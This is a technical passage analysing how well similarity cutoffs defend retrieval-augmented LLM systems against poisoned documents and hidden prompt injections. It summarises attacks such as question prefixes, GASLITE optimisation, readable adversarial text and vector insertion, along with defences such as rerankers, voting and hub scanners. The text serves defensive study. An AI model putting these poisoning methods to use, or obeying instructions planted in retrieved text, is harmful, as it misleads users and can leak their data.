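Conformal methods can also filter what the model writes. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate an answer, split it into claims and score how well each claim is supported. The systems then delete the claims that score below a calibrated threshold and merge the rest into a new answer. A chunk filter limits how often relevant evidence is lost, whereas this filter limits how often a false claim survives. With α = 0.1, all the remaining claims should be true in at least 90% of answers.

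An answer with no claims left counts as true under this definition, so a system can meet the target by deleting every claim. Chen and colleagues found that at high levels of factuality, many outputs were empty or uninformative. They also found that the guarantee failed when the data differed from the calibration set or distractors were present, and concluded that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use.

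Conformal chunk filters may not fail in the same way, because the two methods score different things. But both need new data to resemble the calibration data, and an attacker who adds documents to a collection can make the new data differ. Many of the scoring methods in the study also judge a claim by checking it against the retrieved text, so a false claim copied from a planted document in that text can look well supported.

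## Which injected text a cutoff stops

A similarity cutoff stops injected text that has little to do with the query, but in a large collection top-k retrieval usually excludes such text anyway. If a planted chunk scores higher than the clean ones, a cutoff can't remove it without removing them too. The premise that harmful text scores low therefore holds for careless injections, but fails when an attacker copies the target question into the document or hides an instruction in a page that already ranks well.

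### The condition for entry

Suppose an attacker plants one chunk, p. Write c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₃ … for the scores of the clean chunks for a query q, from highest to lowest. Top-k admits p if fewer than k clean chunks outscore it, so p must score at least c_k, the score of the k-th clean chunk (counting ties in the attacker's favour). The cutoff admits p if it scores at least τ. Both conditions apply, so p reaches the prompt exactly when

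s(q, p) ≥ max(τ, c_k)

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar condition for top-k alone. Adding a cutoff τ makes it harder for a planted chunk to be retrieved only if τ is higher than c_k, the score of the k-th best clean chunk. If k = 3 and the best clean chunks score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.77, a planted chunk needs a score of 0.77 whether the cutoff is 0, 0.5 or 0.75.

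In large collections, c_k can easily exceed the cutoff. With e5-large-v2, for example, a cutoff of 0.75 kept almost all of the 1,000 chunks that Raelijohn and colleagues retrieved per query. The fifth clean chunk must therefore have scored above 0.75 for nearly every query, so in a system with k = 5 this cutoff would hardly ever block a planted chunk that top-k lets in. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same cutoff kept only about 12 chunks per query, so it would be stricter than top-k for some queries, but it would also remove many relevant chunks.

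When an attacker plants several chunks, top-k sets a higher minimum score for each additional one to enter the prompt, while the cutoff τ is the same for all of them. The j-th best planted chunk must score at least max(τ, c_{k−j+1}), where c_i is the score of the i-th best clean chunk. With k = 5, the best planted chunk must score at least as high as the fifth-best clean chunk, the second-best must match the fourth, and the attacker fills the whole prompt only if all five planted chunks match the best clean one.

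A planted chunk must score at least c_k to have any effect, so the successful ones tend to score high. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats an unusually high score as a sign of poisoning, whereas a minimum cutoff removes only low-scoring chunks.

### How a higher cutoff can raise the planted share

If the planted chunk outscores the best clean one, so that s(q, p) > c₁, no cutoff can remove it without also removing every clean chunk. Keeping any clean chunk requires τ ≤ c₁, which means τ < s(q, p), so the planted chunk is kept too. Calibrating the scores doesn't change this, because calibration preserves their order within a query.

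Suppose k = 5, the fake encyclopaedia entry that dates the first moon landing to 1971 scores 0.86, and the four best clean chunks score 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.52.

| Cutoff τ | Clean chunks kept | Planted chunks kept | Planted share of the prompt's chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 1 |
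| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | – |

At a cutoff of 0.85, the forgery is the only document the model receives. At 0.90, the model receives none, unless the system always keeps the top chunk, as Marker Inc. Korea's filter does. Such a system would pass on the forgery at any cutoff.

A cutoff can do better if the planted chunk ranks lower, but the chunk's share of the prompt still rises before it falls. If the forgery ranks third of five, its share goes from one in five to one in four and then one in three as the cutoff removes the two clean chunks below it. A slightly higher cutoff then removes the forgery and leaves the two clean chunks above it. A developer who raises τ cautiously may therefore stop when the forgery makes up the largest part of the prompt.

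How much the share matters depends on the attack. A false date is more convincing when no other chunk contradicts it, and a cutoff can remove the correct passage that would. Even with the correct passage in the prompt, one highly misleading passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points in tests by Amiraz and colleagues. The share probably matters less for a hidden instruction, because the instruction doesn't compete with other chunks as an answer to the question. One copy in the prompt may be enough if the model tends to follow such instructions.

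### Unrelated text attached to medical questions

An attacker can make unrelated text rank highly by copying the target question to the start of the document, a trick known as a question prefix. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on medical search in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. Each of their poisoned documents was a question followed by a payload, the text the attacker wants the model to read.

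Xian and colleagues used five kinds of payload: a fictitious person's contact details, invented medical diagnoses, and false passages written for three sets of general-knowledge questions. One of those passages claimed that the Dutch wear purple on their national holiday. They combined the payloads with five sets of medical questions, three encoders and three collections (medical textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls and about two million PubMed abstracts), for a total of 225 configurations. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned document was among the top two results for its question.

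Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the three collections and five payloads.

| Question set | Average length in tokens | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 177 | 98–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% |
| MMLU | 63 | 71–85% | 69–95% | 80–84% |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 68–83% | 63–92% | 61–68% |
| PubMedQA | 24 | 89–99% | 78–98% | 71–84% |
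| BioASQ | 17 | 81–99% | 80–98% | 58–64% |

The attack was weakest with Contriever on the short questions of BioASQ and MedMCQA, where it failed for about 40% of questions. It almost always worked on MedQA, whose questions are case histories. Xian and colleagues conjecture that a payload changes the meaning of a long question less than that of a short one. This fits the MedQA results, but they use it to explain the results on PubMedQA, whose questions average only 24 tokens by their count.

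Xian and colleagues report that the poisoned document ranked first for 56% to 100% of the questions. They did not test a cutoff, but for those questions no cutoff on the same score could have removed the poisoned document and kept any clean evidence.

Some of the figures may be unreliable. For MedCPT and Contriever, 42 of the 50 success rates are identical to two decimals on StatPearls and PubMed, although the PubMed sample is almost seven times as large. A larger collection should normally contain more strong competing texts, which would make the attack somewhat harder.

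Users will rarely type the attacker's question word for word, so Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions in three of the sets and searched the textbooks again. On MedQA the attack still succeeded at least 86% of the time. On MMLU the average fell from 83% to 69%, and one combination dropped to 52%. They call the decrease slight, which fits MedQA better than MMLU. With Contriever on PubMedQA, success rose from 80–84% to 92–98%, which is hard to explain. The attacker evidently doesn't need the exact wording. In a smaller test on Australian legal questions, which used the original wording, success ranged from 78% to 92%.

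### Why the payload hardly lowers the score

Xian and colleagues explain these results by a property that they call orthogonal augmentation. Write f(q) for the vector of a question q, f(t) for the vector of a payload t, and [q ⊕ t] for the question followed by the payload. If f(q) and f(t) are close to perpendicular, then

f([q ⊕ t]) ≈ f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

The payload moves the vector, but almost at a right angle to the question. The inner product is therefore nearly the same as if the document were a bare copy of the question:

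f(q) · f([q ⊕ t]) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

For example, if f(q) = (3, 4) and v = (−4, 3), the document's vector is (−1, 7). Its inner product with the question's vector is −3 + 28 = 25, the same as that of the question's vector with itself.

In their measurements, appending text changed the inner product by less than 5% on average with Contriever and less than 2% with MedCPT. The average angle between v and the question was between 92 and 99 degrees. These two results don't quite agree, because an angle above 90 degrees implies a negative change and the reported changes are positive, though they may be absolute values. Either way, the changes were small, even for texts whose vectors were far from perpendicular to the question's.

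Texts on related subjects can have nearly perpendicular vectors. Two random batches of MedQA questions were about 70 degrees apart, although all the questions were about medicine or biology. An attacker could therefore attach false medical advice as easily as a passage about Dutch clothing.

The cosine is a little stricter than the inner product, because it also divides by the document vector's length. In the example, it falls from 1 to 25/(5 × √50) ≈ 0.71. In general, if v is r times as long as f(q), the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²). A payload that moves the vector far enough can therefore fail a cosine cutoff without changing the inner product.

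But the clean results are not very close to the question either. Xian and colleagues measured the angle between each question and its five best clean results from the textbooks. It averaged about 70 degrees with Contriever (a cosine of about 0.34) and between 41 and 53 degrees with MedCPT (cosines of about 0.75 to 0.60), depending on the question set. The poisoned document would need a v about 2.7 times as long as the question's vector to end up as far from the question as the average clean result with Contriever, and 0.9 to 1.3 times as long with MedCPT.

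The inner products show a similar gap. The table gives the average inner product between a question and its clean results, divided by the average inner product of a question with itself.

| Question set | Contriever | MedCPT |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28% | 53% |
| MedQA | 15% | 69% |
| BioASQ | 23% | 52% |
| Second column labelled MedQA, probably PubMedQA | 28% | 45% |
| MedMCQA | 25% | 46% |

Xian and colleagues write that the clean results reach less than 25% of the question's inner product with itself, but two of the five Contriever ratios exceed 25% and all the MedCPT ratios are far above it. The gap between clean and poisoned documents is still large, since a poisoned document should come close to 100%. To keep an average clean result for MedQA with MedCPT, a cutoff could be no higher than 69% of the question's inner product with itself, and the poisoned document would pass easily.

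These averages explain why the attack usually works but not where it fails. Contriever has the wider gap but also the lowest success rates. For about four in ten BioASQ questions, either the payload moved the vector in an unhelpful direction or at least two clean documents matched much better than average.

### Injections with no connection to the query

Many injections won't contain a copied question. An attacker may just write an instruction, such as one telling the model to send private files to an outside server, and place it where the system will index it. Whether a cutoff helps against such text depends on how often ordinary queries retrieve it.

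Chang and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations of indirect prompt injection often could not show this, because they made sure that the model would read the malicious text. Some put the text in the latest email and had the user ask about that email. Others built a collection around a single malicious text, or required the user's query to contain special trigger words.

Chang and colleagues instead added malicious text to eleven collections from BEIR, a set of public search benchmarks covering subjects such as news, finance and scientific abstracts. The largest held 8.8 million documents. Natural queries never retrieved the unoptimised text, whatever the collection size or query length.

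Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, got the same result with toxic statements. They added the statements to the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and searched with 50 unrelated real queries. No statement reached the top ten for any query with any of the nine encoders.

For the five encoders that use cosine similarity, the statements' reported average scores were 0.001 (an MPNet model), 0.016 (MiniLM), 0.166 (Arctic), 0.397 (GTR-T5) and 0.685 (E5). A cutoff of 0.25 would therefore stop the typical statement with three of these encoders, and a cutoff of 0.50 would stop it with four. E5 would need a cutoff of about 0.70 or higher. In these tests, a cutoff would have made no practical difference, because millions of better matches had already kept the statements out of the top ten.

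So the second premise is correct for careless injections, at least with a cutoff that suits the encoder. But an attacker can easily write a more careful one. When Ben-Tov and Sharif appended the target query to the statement, the combined text reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of the queries, depending on the encoder. Text optimised to rank highly did even better.

### Instructions hidden in relevant pages

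An injection can also score high because of the text around it, as with the instruction in white text on the web page about lunar flight.

Suppose a chunk has nine visible sentences and one hidden sentence. Each visible sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the query and 0.5 with each other visible sentence. The hidden sentence has a similarity of 0.1 with the query and 0.2 with each visible sentence. If the chunk's vector is the average of its sentence vectors, the chunk scores 0.80 without the hidden sentence and 0.78 with it, so a cutoff of 0.75 keeps it either way. But if the software puts the hidden sentence in its own chunk, that chunk scores only 0.1 and almost any cutoff removes it.

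In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how far an injection moves a real page's vector. They collected manufacturers' product pages and added text that told language models to recommend the product. The text for a beard trimmer said that "the following product should always be listed first" and praised its blades and battery. The median cosine between the original and manipulated pages was 0.93, compared with 0.47 between two arbitrary pages from the dataset. Almost all the manipulated pages had a cosine of at least 0.8 with their originals.

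The two versions can score differently for the same query even though the cosine between them is 0.93. If the original page has a cosine of 0.70 with the query, the manipulated one could in theory have anything from 0.39 to 0.91, depending on which way its vector moved. If the movement were unrelated to the query, the score would fall to 0.93 × 0.70 ≈ 0.65. The actual fall may be smaller, since the injected text is about the same product. Pfrommer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they did not test whether the manipulated pages kept their places in search results.

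*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested the whole path from search to answer. Its collection contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions in places such as invisible text, image descriptions and zero-width characters. The system retrieved five chunks by default, and its prompt told the model not to follow any instructions in them. Without further defences, the model followed an injected instruction for 24.9% of the queries on average. Invisible text worked best, at 34.0%, and labels written for screen readers worked worst, at 9.6%.

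A model can only follow an instruction that is in its input, so unless the automatic scoring was wrong, the system must have retrieved an injected chunk for at least a quarter of the queries. This is consistent with the finding that natural queries never retrieve unoptimised injections, because Chang and colleagues hid a single malicious text in each collection, while many of Guo and Wei's pages carried an instruction, and the text around it could match the query. Neither result measures how often users of a live system retrieve injected text, which depends on how many pages attackers have altered.

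Guo and Wei found that raising k from 3 to 10 slightly increased the success of instructions hidden in web page code. This is expected from the entry condition, because c_k falls as k grows. They did not test a similarity cutoff, which would probably remove few of these injections without also removing the useful text around them, since both are in the same chunk.

### When the collection runs out of good matches

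A cutoff helps most against planted text when the collection has fewer than k relevant chunks for a query. Suppose a company's handbook has three chunks on parental leave, which score 0.82, 0.77 and 0.73. The next two clean chunks are about parking and expenses, and score 0.38 and 0.35. An attacker has planted an instruction that scores 0.44. With k = 5, c_k is 0.35, so top-k ranks the planted chunk fourth and sends it to the model. A cutoff of 0.5 removes the planted chunk and the one about parking, and keeps all three chunks on parental leave.

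Lowering k to 3 would work equally well for this query, but it would lose evidence for a query with five relevant chunks. The cutoff would keep all five if they scored above 0.5. Situations like this are probably more common in small collections, such as one person's files or a new company's documentation, than in the collections of millions that researchers use for benchmarks.

When a customer writes only "Hello", no chunk is relevant, but top-k still returns the highest-scoring ones, so a planted chunk can get in even with a low score. In Veturi and colleagues' data, nearly all the articles retrieved for such messages scored below 0.7. A cutoff at that level would remove those articles and most unrelated injections.

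An attacker can also exploit a gap in the collection. If the handbook doesn't mention parental leave for contractors, someone could plant a page with that title and a false policy. No clean chunk covers that subject, so c_k may be low and the cutoff may be the only barrier. But a page on exactly the subject of the query should score about as high as a genuine answer, so a cutoff that would accept a real policy will probably accept the false one. It may then remove all the other chunks.

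### Queries meant to probe the system

Cutoffs also stop some attacks that involve no planted text. Raelijohn and colleagues used three kinds of handmade probe to identify a system's encoder: random strings, instructions such as "Short answer only", and questions about the system itself, such as "Who is your developer or creator?" They wrote eleven probes of each kind and compared them with 7,433 ordinary questions that a language model had generated from the documents. The table shows how many probes and questions singled out the right encoder from the thirteen candidates. At each cutoff, the results for the handmade probes were the same with k = 3 and k = 5.

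| Cutoff | Random strings | Instructions | Questions about the system | Ordinary questions, k = 3 | Ordinary questions, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1,249 | 4,547 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 1,247 | 4,545 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 580 | 2,244 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 194 | 721 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 |

A cutoff of 0.50 stops all 33 handmade probes, presumably because nothing in the collection resembles them, but it doesn't stop an attacker who asks ordinary questions. With k = 3 and no cutoff, an attacker who picks ordinary questions at random needs about 6 attempts on average to find one that identifies the encoder. The average rises to about 13 at a cutoff of 0.50 and 38 at 0.60. With k = 5, it is only 3 or 4 at 0.50. An attacker can also identify the encoder by combining several questions that each rule out some of the candidates.

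With a cutoff of 0.75 and k = 3, the average rises to more than 900 attempts, which is much better protection, but only some encoders still retrieve well at that cutoff.

Raelijohn and colleagues list poisoning a collection among the attacks that become easier once an attacker knows the encoder. The attacker can run a copy of it and check how high a document would score before planting it. A cutoff that hides the encoder could therefore make planted text slightly harder to write, even if it doesn't remove that text once it is in the collection.

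The attack relies on comparing retrieved chunks, so operators could instead hide the chunks from users. Raelijohn and colleagues note that users could then no longer check where an answer came from. Users would also find it harder to notice when an answer came from a planted document.

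## How text can be optimised to pass a cutoff

An attacker who has a copy of the encoder can do better than paste the target question into a document. Software can change the document's words, check the score after each change and keep the changes that raise it. When the attacker knows the exact query, the document often scores above 0.95, which no practical cutoff would reject. Text that has to match many different queries scores lower, so a strict cutoff can stop some of it, but sometimes only by removing the correct matches too.

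### Long vectors

Zhong and colleagues demonstrated an early version of this attack in 2023. Their passages about chemtrails had to begin with a fixed slogan, but in most of their experiments the software could choose all 50 tokens. It searched for a passage whose vector p had the highest average inner product with m sample queries:

(q₁ · p + … + qₘ · p) / m

They then tested the passages on new questions. With the Contriever encoder, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84% of the test questions in Natural Questions. With the four other encoders, a single passage did so for at most 1%, but 500 passages were enough to affect at least half of the questions with every encoder.

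The passages that worked against Contriever had unusually long vectors. Take a query q = (0.6, 0.8) and a planted passage p = (1, 0). Both have length 1, so their inner product and their cosine are both 0.6, and a cutoff of 0.9 rejects the passage. If the attacker finds a text whose vector points the same way but is three times as long, p = (3, 0), the inner product rises to 1.8 and the passage gets in. The cosine is still 0.6. In general, for any positive t:

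q · (tp) = t (q · p), but cos(q, tp) = cos(q, p)

A long vector can also help a passage pass the cutoff for many queries at once. The query (0.6, −0.8) points in a very different direction from the first one, but its inner product with (3, 0) is also 1.8. Making the vector longer fails only for queries at 90 degrees or more to it.

Zhong and colleagues tested a defence that caps the length of every passage vector. With a cap of 1.75, the success rate of an attack on Contriever using 50 optimised passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and ordinary retrieval accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Ranking by the cosine stopped the attack completely but lowered accuracy to 49.8%. However, these passages were optimised for the inner product, so the test doesn't show that encoders using the cosine are safe.

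### One passage for many queries

With a cosine score, the attacker has to get the direction of the vector right. GASLITE, an attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif introduced in 2024 and published at a security conference in 2025, does this by aiming at the average of the sample queries. It keeps the attacker's message at the start of the passage and optimises about 100 tokens after it to maximise

q̄ · p, where q̄ = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m

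This is the same objective that Zhong and colleagues used, because the average of a text's inner products with the query vectors equals its inner product with their average. The attacker therefore needs to match only that average vector, however many queries there are.

It also shows how well the attack can do. If all vectors have length 1, the best passage points in the same direction as q̄, and its average cosine with the queries is the length of q̄. That length depends on how similar the queries are to each other:

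‖q̄‖² = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) s̄

where s̄ is the average cosine between two different queries. For a large number of queries, the highest possible average score is therefore close to √s̄. If queries about one phone brand have an average cosine of 0.64 with each other, a single passage can average 0.80. If queries on unrelated subjects have an average cosine of 0.09, it can average only 0.30, and a cutoff of 0.5 should stop it for most of them.

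The limit varies between encoders because some embed all texts within a narrow cone. In the same tests by Ben-Tov and Sharif, unrelated statements and queries had an average cosine of 0.685 with E5 and 0.016 with a MiniLM model. If unrelated queries are about as similar to each other, one passage could have an average similarity of roughly 0.83 to all of them with E5, but only 0.13 with MiniLM. A cutoff of 0.75 would let such a passage through with E5, while a cutoff of 0.25 would stop it with MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif found E5 consistently easier to attack than MiniLM, and across encoders a narrower cone was associated with a higher attack success rate.

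An attacker who can plant several passages can group similar queries and write a passage for each group. The queries within a group have a higher s̄, so each passage can score higher.

### What the attacker has to know

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested GASLITE on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO with nine encoders and three levels of knowledge about the queries.

| What the attacker has | Passages planted | Result on the test queries |
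|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | ranked first for every query, with all nine encoders |
| Sample queries on one subject, such as Harry Potter | 10 | in the top ten for more than half of new queries on that subject, with six of the nine encoders |
| Sample queries on all subjects | 100 | in the top ten for 5% to 20% of new queries, with most encoders |

They also report the average similarity scores for known queries. The table compares GASLITE's scores with those from the simpler method of copying the query into the passage, for the five encoders that use cosine similarity.

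| Encoder | Message with copied query | Message with optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.881 | 0.971 |
| MiniLM | 0.618 | 0.974 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.785 | 0.957 |
| MPNet | 0.601 | 0.955 |
| Arctic | 0.635 | 0.832 |

A cutoff of 0.75 would block the average copied query with three of these encoders, but not the average optimised passage with any of them. In tests by Raelijohn and colleagues, the same cutoff reduced recall by more than half with a MiniLM encoder. To block the optimised text, the cutoff would have to be close to 1, and almost no legitimate chunk scores that high.

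Attacks on whole subjects get lower scores because √s̄ limits them, so a strict cutoff might stop some of the passages that reached the top ten. The cutoff would have to be higher than the tenth-best clean score to make any difference, because a passage must already beat that score to enter the top ten.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran two tests in more realistic settings. In one, they advertised an invented phone among passages promoting real brands. None of the ten copies of the plain advertisement reached the top ten for new phone queries. With optimised text added, at least one copy reached the top ten for 76% of the queries, about as often as a passage that mentioned the iPhone.

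In the second, they hid ten passages disparaging Harry Potter in the text of the novels and loaded the novels into OpenWebUI, an application for chatting with one's own documents. They had optimised the passages on web search queries and did not control how the application cut the text into chunks. Even so, a planted passage reached the top three for 65% of 20 questions about the character, and 35% of the answers turned negative. Without the optimised text, the message reached the top three for 5% of the questions.

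Optimising text in this way requires a copy of the encoder. Many systems use public models, so a copy is often easy to get, but passages optimised for one encoder may not work on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they tested their passages on other encoders, even closely related ones.

### Optimised text that people can read

Text optimised only for similarity tends to be gibberish. One GASLITE passage about Harry Potter, for example, contains the words "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". Filters can detect such text by its perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words poorly. Ben-Tov and Sharif set a filter's limit just high enough to keep every clean passage, and it removed the ordinary GASLITE passages. But when they also optimised the passages for low perplexity, the attack kept most of its success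 on E5 despite the filter.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, also optimised for readability. A language model proposes continuations of a passage, and the software keeps those with the best combined score for readability and similarity to the target queries. To measure readability, they ask the same language model whether the text is readable and use the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The attacker must be able to score texts with the encoder but doesn't need access to its internal workings.

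In tests on queries containing a chosen word, usually with three planted passages for each word, at least one passage reached the top five for 46.0% of the queries with Contriever, 23.5% with the larger encoder GTE-Qwen2 and 19.5% with GTE. Adding optimised text to existing misinformation articles raised the share of related queries that retrieved the article in the top five from 4.5% to 33.5% with Contriever and from 16.5% to 43.0% with GTE-Qwen2.

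Zhang and colleagues then set each filter to catch 80% of the optimised passages and counted how many legitimate documents it also removed. They compared the results with those for BEAST, a similar method that aims for low perplexity but not readability.

| Filter | Clean documents lost to catch 80% of BEAST's text | Clean documents lost to catch 80% of the readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, measured with Llama 2 | 13.3% | 16.7% |
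| Readability, as scored by GPT-4o | 0.0% | 63.3% |

In a collection of one million chunks, the readability filter would remove 633,000 clean chunks and still miss a fifth of the planted ones. The perplexity filter would remove 167,000 clean chunks, which is also far too many. Both figures come from specific 2024 set-ups, and a newer model with a better prompt might separate the texts more cleanly. The attack is also limited because its passages transfer poorly to other encoders.

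For each target question, *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) takes the real passage that already ranks first and changes some of its words, balancing similarity to the question against perplexity. A language model then adds a sentence with a false answer in the same style. In a collection of 361,000 passages, the altered passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of Natural Questions queries with Contriever as the retriever. Llama 2 endorsed the false answer for 57.5%, as judged by GPT-4. On the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, the figures were 81.3% and 54.8%. Any cutoff that removed an altered passage from the top ten would also remove the tenth-best clean passage.

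Qian's optimised documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for clean ones. A filter with a limit of 50, which fewer than 5% of clean passages exceed, caught only 8.7% of the optimised documents. The same filter caught 94.2% of the documents from Joint-GCG, an attack that ignores fluency. Two more elaborate detectors caught about a third of Qian's documents. Ten people with research experience in language processing found 14.7% of the optimised documents suspicious, compared with 7.3% of clean ones. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference was not statistically significant, but a larger study might confirm it.

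Unlike the earlier attacks, this one transferred fairly well. Documents optimised for Contriever reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of queries across five other retrieval systems, including commercial encoders from OpenAI and Cohere. This may be because the documents already matched the question well before they were optimised, so their ranking didn't have to depend on the quirks of one encoder.

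Some of the results are surprising. Adding a false sentence to the original top-ranked passage, without optimising it first, reduced the top-ten rate to 38.2%, whereas Xian and colleagues found that even unrelated text hardly lowered the score of a copied question. The rate for optimised documents was exactly 84.6% whether they had no false sentence, one from a fixed template or one written for the passage. Qian explains that these versions share the same optimised text, but the added sentences should still change the vectors and therefore at least a few ranks. An independent replication would be useful.

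### Rerankers and layered defences

A document optimised for the encoder may not score well with a reranker. Qian tested a small reranker alone and with other defences. These included hybrid search, which combines vector search with keyword matching, and a majority vote among answers that the language model generates separately from each chunk. The adapted attacks also include the reranker's score in the optimisation.

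| Defence | Planted document in the top ten | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Reranker, adapted attack | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid search and reranker, adapted attack | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Vote among 5 chunks | 84.6% | 38.2% |
| Hybrid search, reranker and vote among 5 chunks | 67.3% | 25.6% |
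| Hybrid search, reranker and vote among 10 chunks | 67.3% | 21.3% |

Together, the defences reduce the share of false answers by more than half, though none stops the attack alone. Voting among five chunks contributes most, because one planted document counts as only one vote. Voting also makes the full combination about six times as slow as the undefended system, or eleven times with ten chunks. The last two rows show results for the ordinary attack, so one adapted to those defences would probably do better. An attacker who planted several documents per question could also win more votes.

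Larger rerankers helped too. MonoT5-base, ten times the size of the small version, reduced the top-ten rate to 68.4%, compared with 73.2% for the small version. A larger collection also made the attack less effective because planted documents competed with more passages. The share of false answers fell from 59.8% with 100,000 passages to 41.5% with 21 million.

### Hubs

Some items, called hubs, rank high for many unrelated queries even when nobody has planted them. Hubs are common in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. An attacker can create one by placing an item near the average of many queries, as GASLITE does.

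Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) give an example from image search in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. The group, which overlaps with the Adversarial Decoding team, used 100 sample captions to slightly alter the pixels of an ordinary picture. When they searched a collection of 5,000 images with 25,000 captions, the altered picture ranked first for 21,136 captions. The strongest natural hub, an unaltered image that ranks highly for many queries, ranked first for only 102.

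With ImageBind, the encoder in this test, the altered picture had an average cosine similarity of only 0.392 with the captions, so a cutoff of 0.5 would remove it for most queries even though it ranks first. But the correct images averaged only 0.311 with their own captions, so the same cutoff would remove most of them too. Any cutoff low enough to keep a correct image with the average score would also keep an altered picture with the average score.

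These scores fit the limit derived above. Two random captions had an average cosine of 0.219, and √0.219 ≈ 0.47, close to the 0.454 that Zhang and colleagues measured between the captions and their centre. The picture scored near that value. It could outrank the correct images because ImageBind places images and texts in separate regions, so the average cosine between a random image and the texts was 0.014.

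The result probably exaggerates the risk for systems that search text with text, which lack this gap. When the researchers used ImageBind to search for images with images, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries. It still reached the top ten for 87.7%, but that collection held only 200 images. Pixels are also easier to manipulate than words, because small changes to them are hard to see.

One defence lowers the score of any item that matches many queries in a sample bank. It reduced the share of queries for which the universal hub ranked first from 85.1% to zero. It did little against hubs aimed at a narrow group of similar captions, which still ranked first for 95.3% of their target queries, compared with 100% without the defence. A typical query bank contains few queries on the targeted subject, so these hubs don't match an unusual number of queries in it.

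### Inserting vectors directly

An attacker who can write to the database may not need to optimise any text. Some developers download collections that come with ready-made vectors, and a malicious supplier could attach any vector to any text. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one version of this attack, called the Black-Hole Attack, which divides the stored vectors into clusters and inserts malicious vectors at the cluster centres.

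The centre is a good position because, in a space with many dimensions, it is close to all the stored vectors but has almost none of them near it. Suppose the stored vectors lie at distance R from their centre, in directions roughly perpendicular to each other. Any two of them are then √2 R ≈ 1.41R apart, so a vector at the centre is closer to each of them than they are to one another. An ordinary query can likewise be closer to the centre than to the stored vectors.

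When malicious vectors made up about 1% of the collection, at least one reached the top ten for 46% to 94% of queries, depending on the dataset and encoder. The attack worked better with the centres of more than 3,000 clusters than with the centre of the whole collection. It needs far more insertions than GASLITE, which inserted ten passages among 8.8 million, but the attacker doesn't need to know the users' queries.

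Li and colleagues also report how much higher the average cosine with the collection is for a vector at the overall centre than for an average stored vector. The difference was 0.23 or 0.24 for all three encoders tested. For unit vectors, the central vector's average cosine with the collection is √s̄, where s̄ is the average cosine between stored vectors, so the difference is √s̄ − s̄. If the reported figures are averages over the stored vectors, √s̄ must lie between about 0.36 and 0.64, and a cutoff of 0.75 would usually remove the central vector. Vectors at cluster centres should score higher, since the members of a cluster are more alike.

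Operators can largely prevent this attack by encoding all the text themselves, because a harmful message would rarely produce a vector at the centre of a cluster. Filtering is less reliable. Li and colleagues found that a detector worked against only some versions of the attack, and that methods for reducing hubs either made retrieval much less accurate or gave little protection.

### Searching the collection for hubs

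A hub can be detected because it has to appear in many result lists to be useful. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that runs many sample queries and counts how often each item appears near the top of the results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It compares each item's count with the median rather than the mean, which a few extreme hubs would distort.

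A second test looks at how widely the hits are spread. The scanner sorts the sample queries into C clusters and calculates, for each item,

spread = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C) / ln C

where p₁ is the share of the item's hits that come from the first cluster, and so on. The result is 0 if all the hits come from one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all of them. A document about parental leave should have a low value, whereas a universal hub should have a high one. A third test adds a little noise to the queries and checks whether the item still appears.

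On test collections of images and financial text, the scanner found 90% of the planted hubs with an alert budget of 0.2%, and all of them with 0.4%. The alert budget is the share of all items the operator is prepared to review. In a collection of one million documents with ten hubs, a budget of 0.2% means 2,000 alerts, of which about nine would be actual hubs. Reviewing that many once is manageable, but doing it every day would be hard. The scanner's default setting marks the top 1% of items as high risk, which would be 10,000 documents in a collection of this size even if it had no planted hubs.

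Hubs aimed at one subject can escape a scan of the whole collection. Habler and colleagues scanned each subject area separately and found all the targeted hubs that the full scan had missed. Most of the team works at Cisco, which publishes the scanner, so outside tests would strengthen these results.

The method depends on a document appearing in the results for many queries, so it should miss documents written for a single question, which include all those in SilentRetrieval and the GASLITE passages that scored above 0.95.

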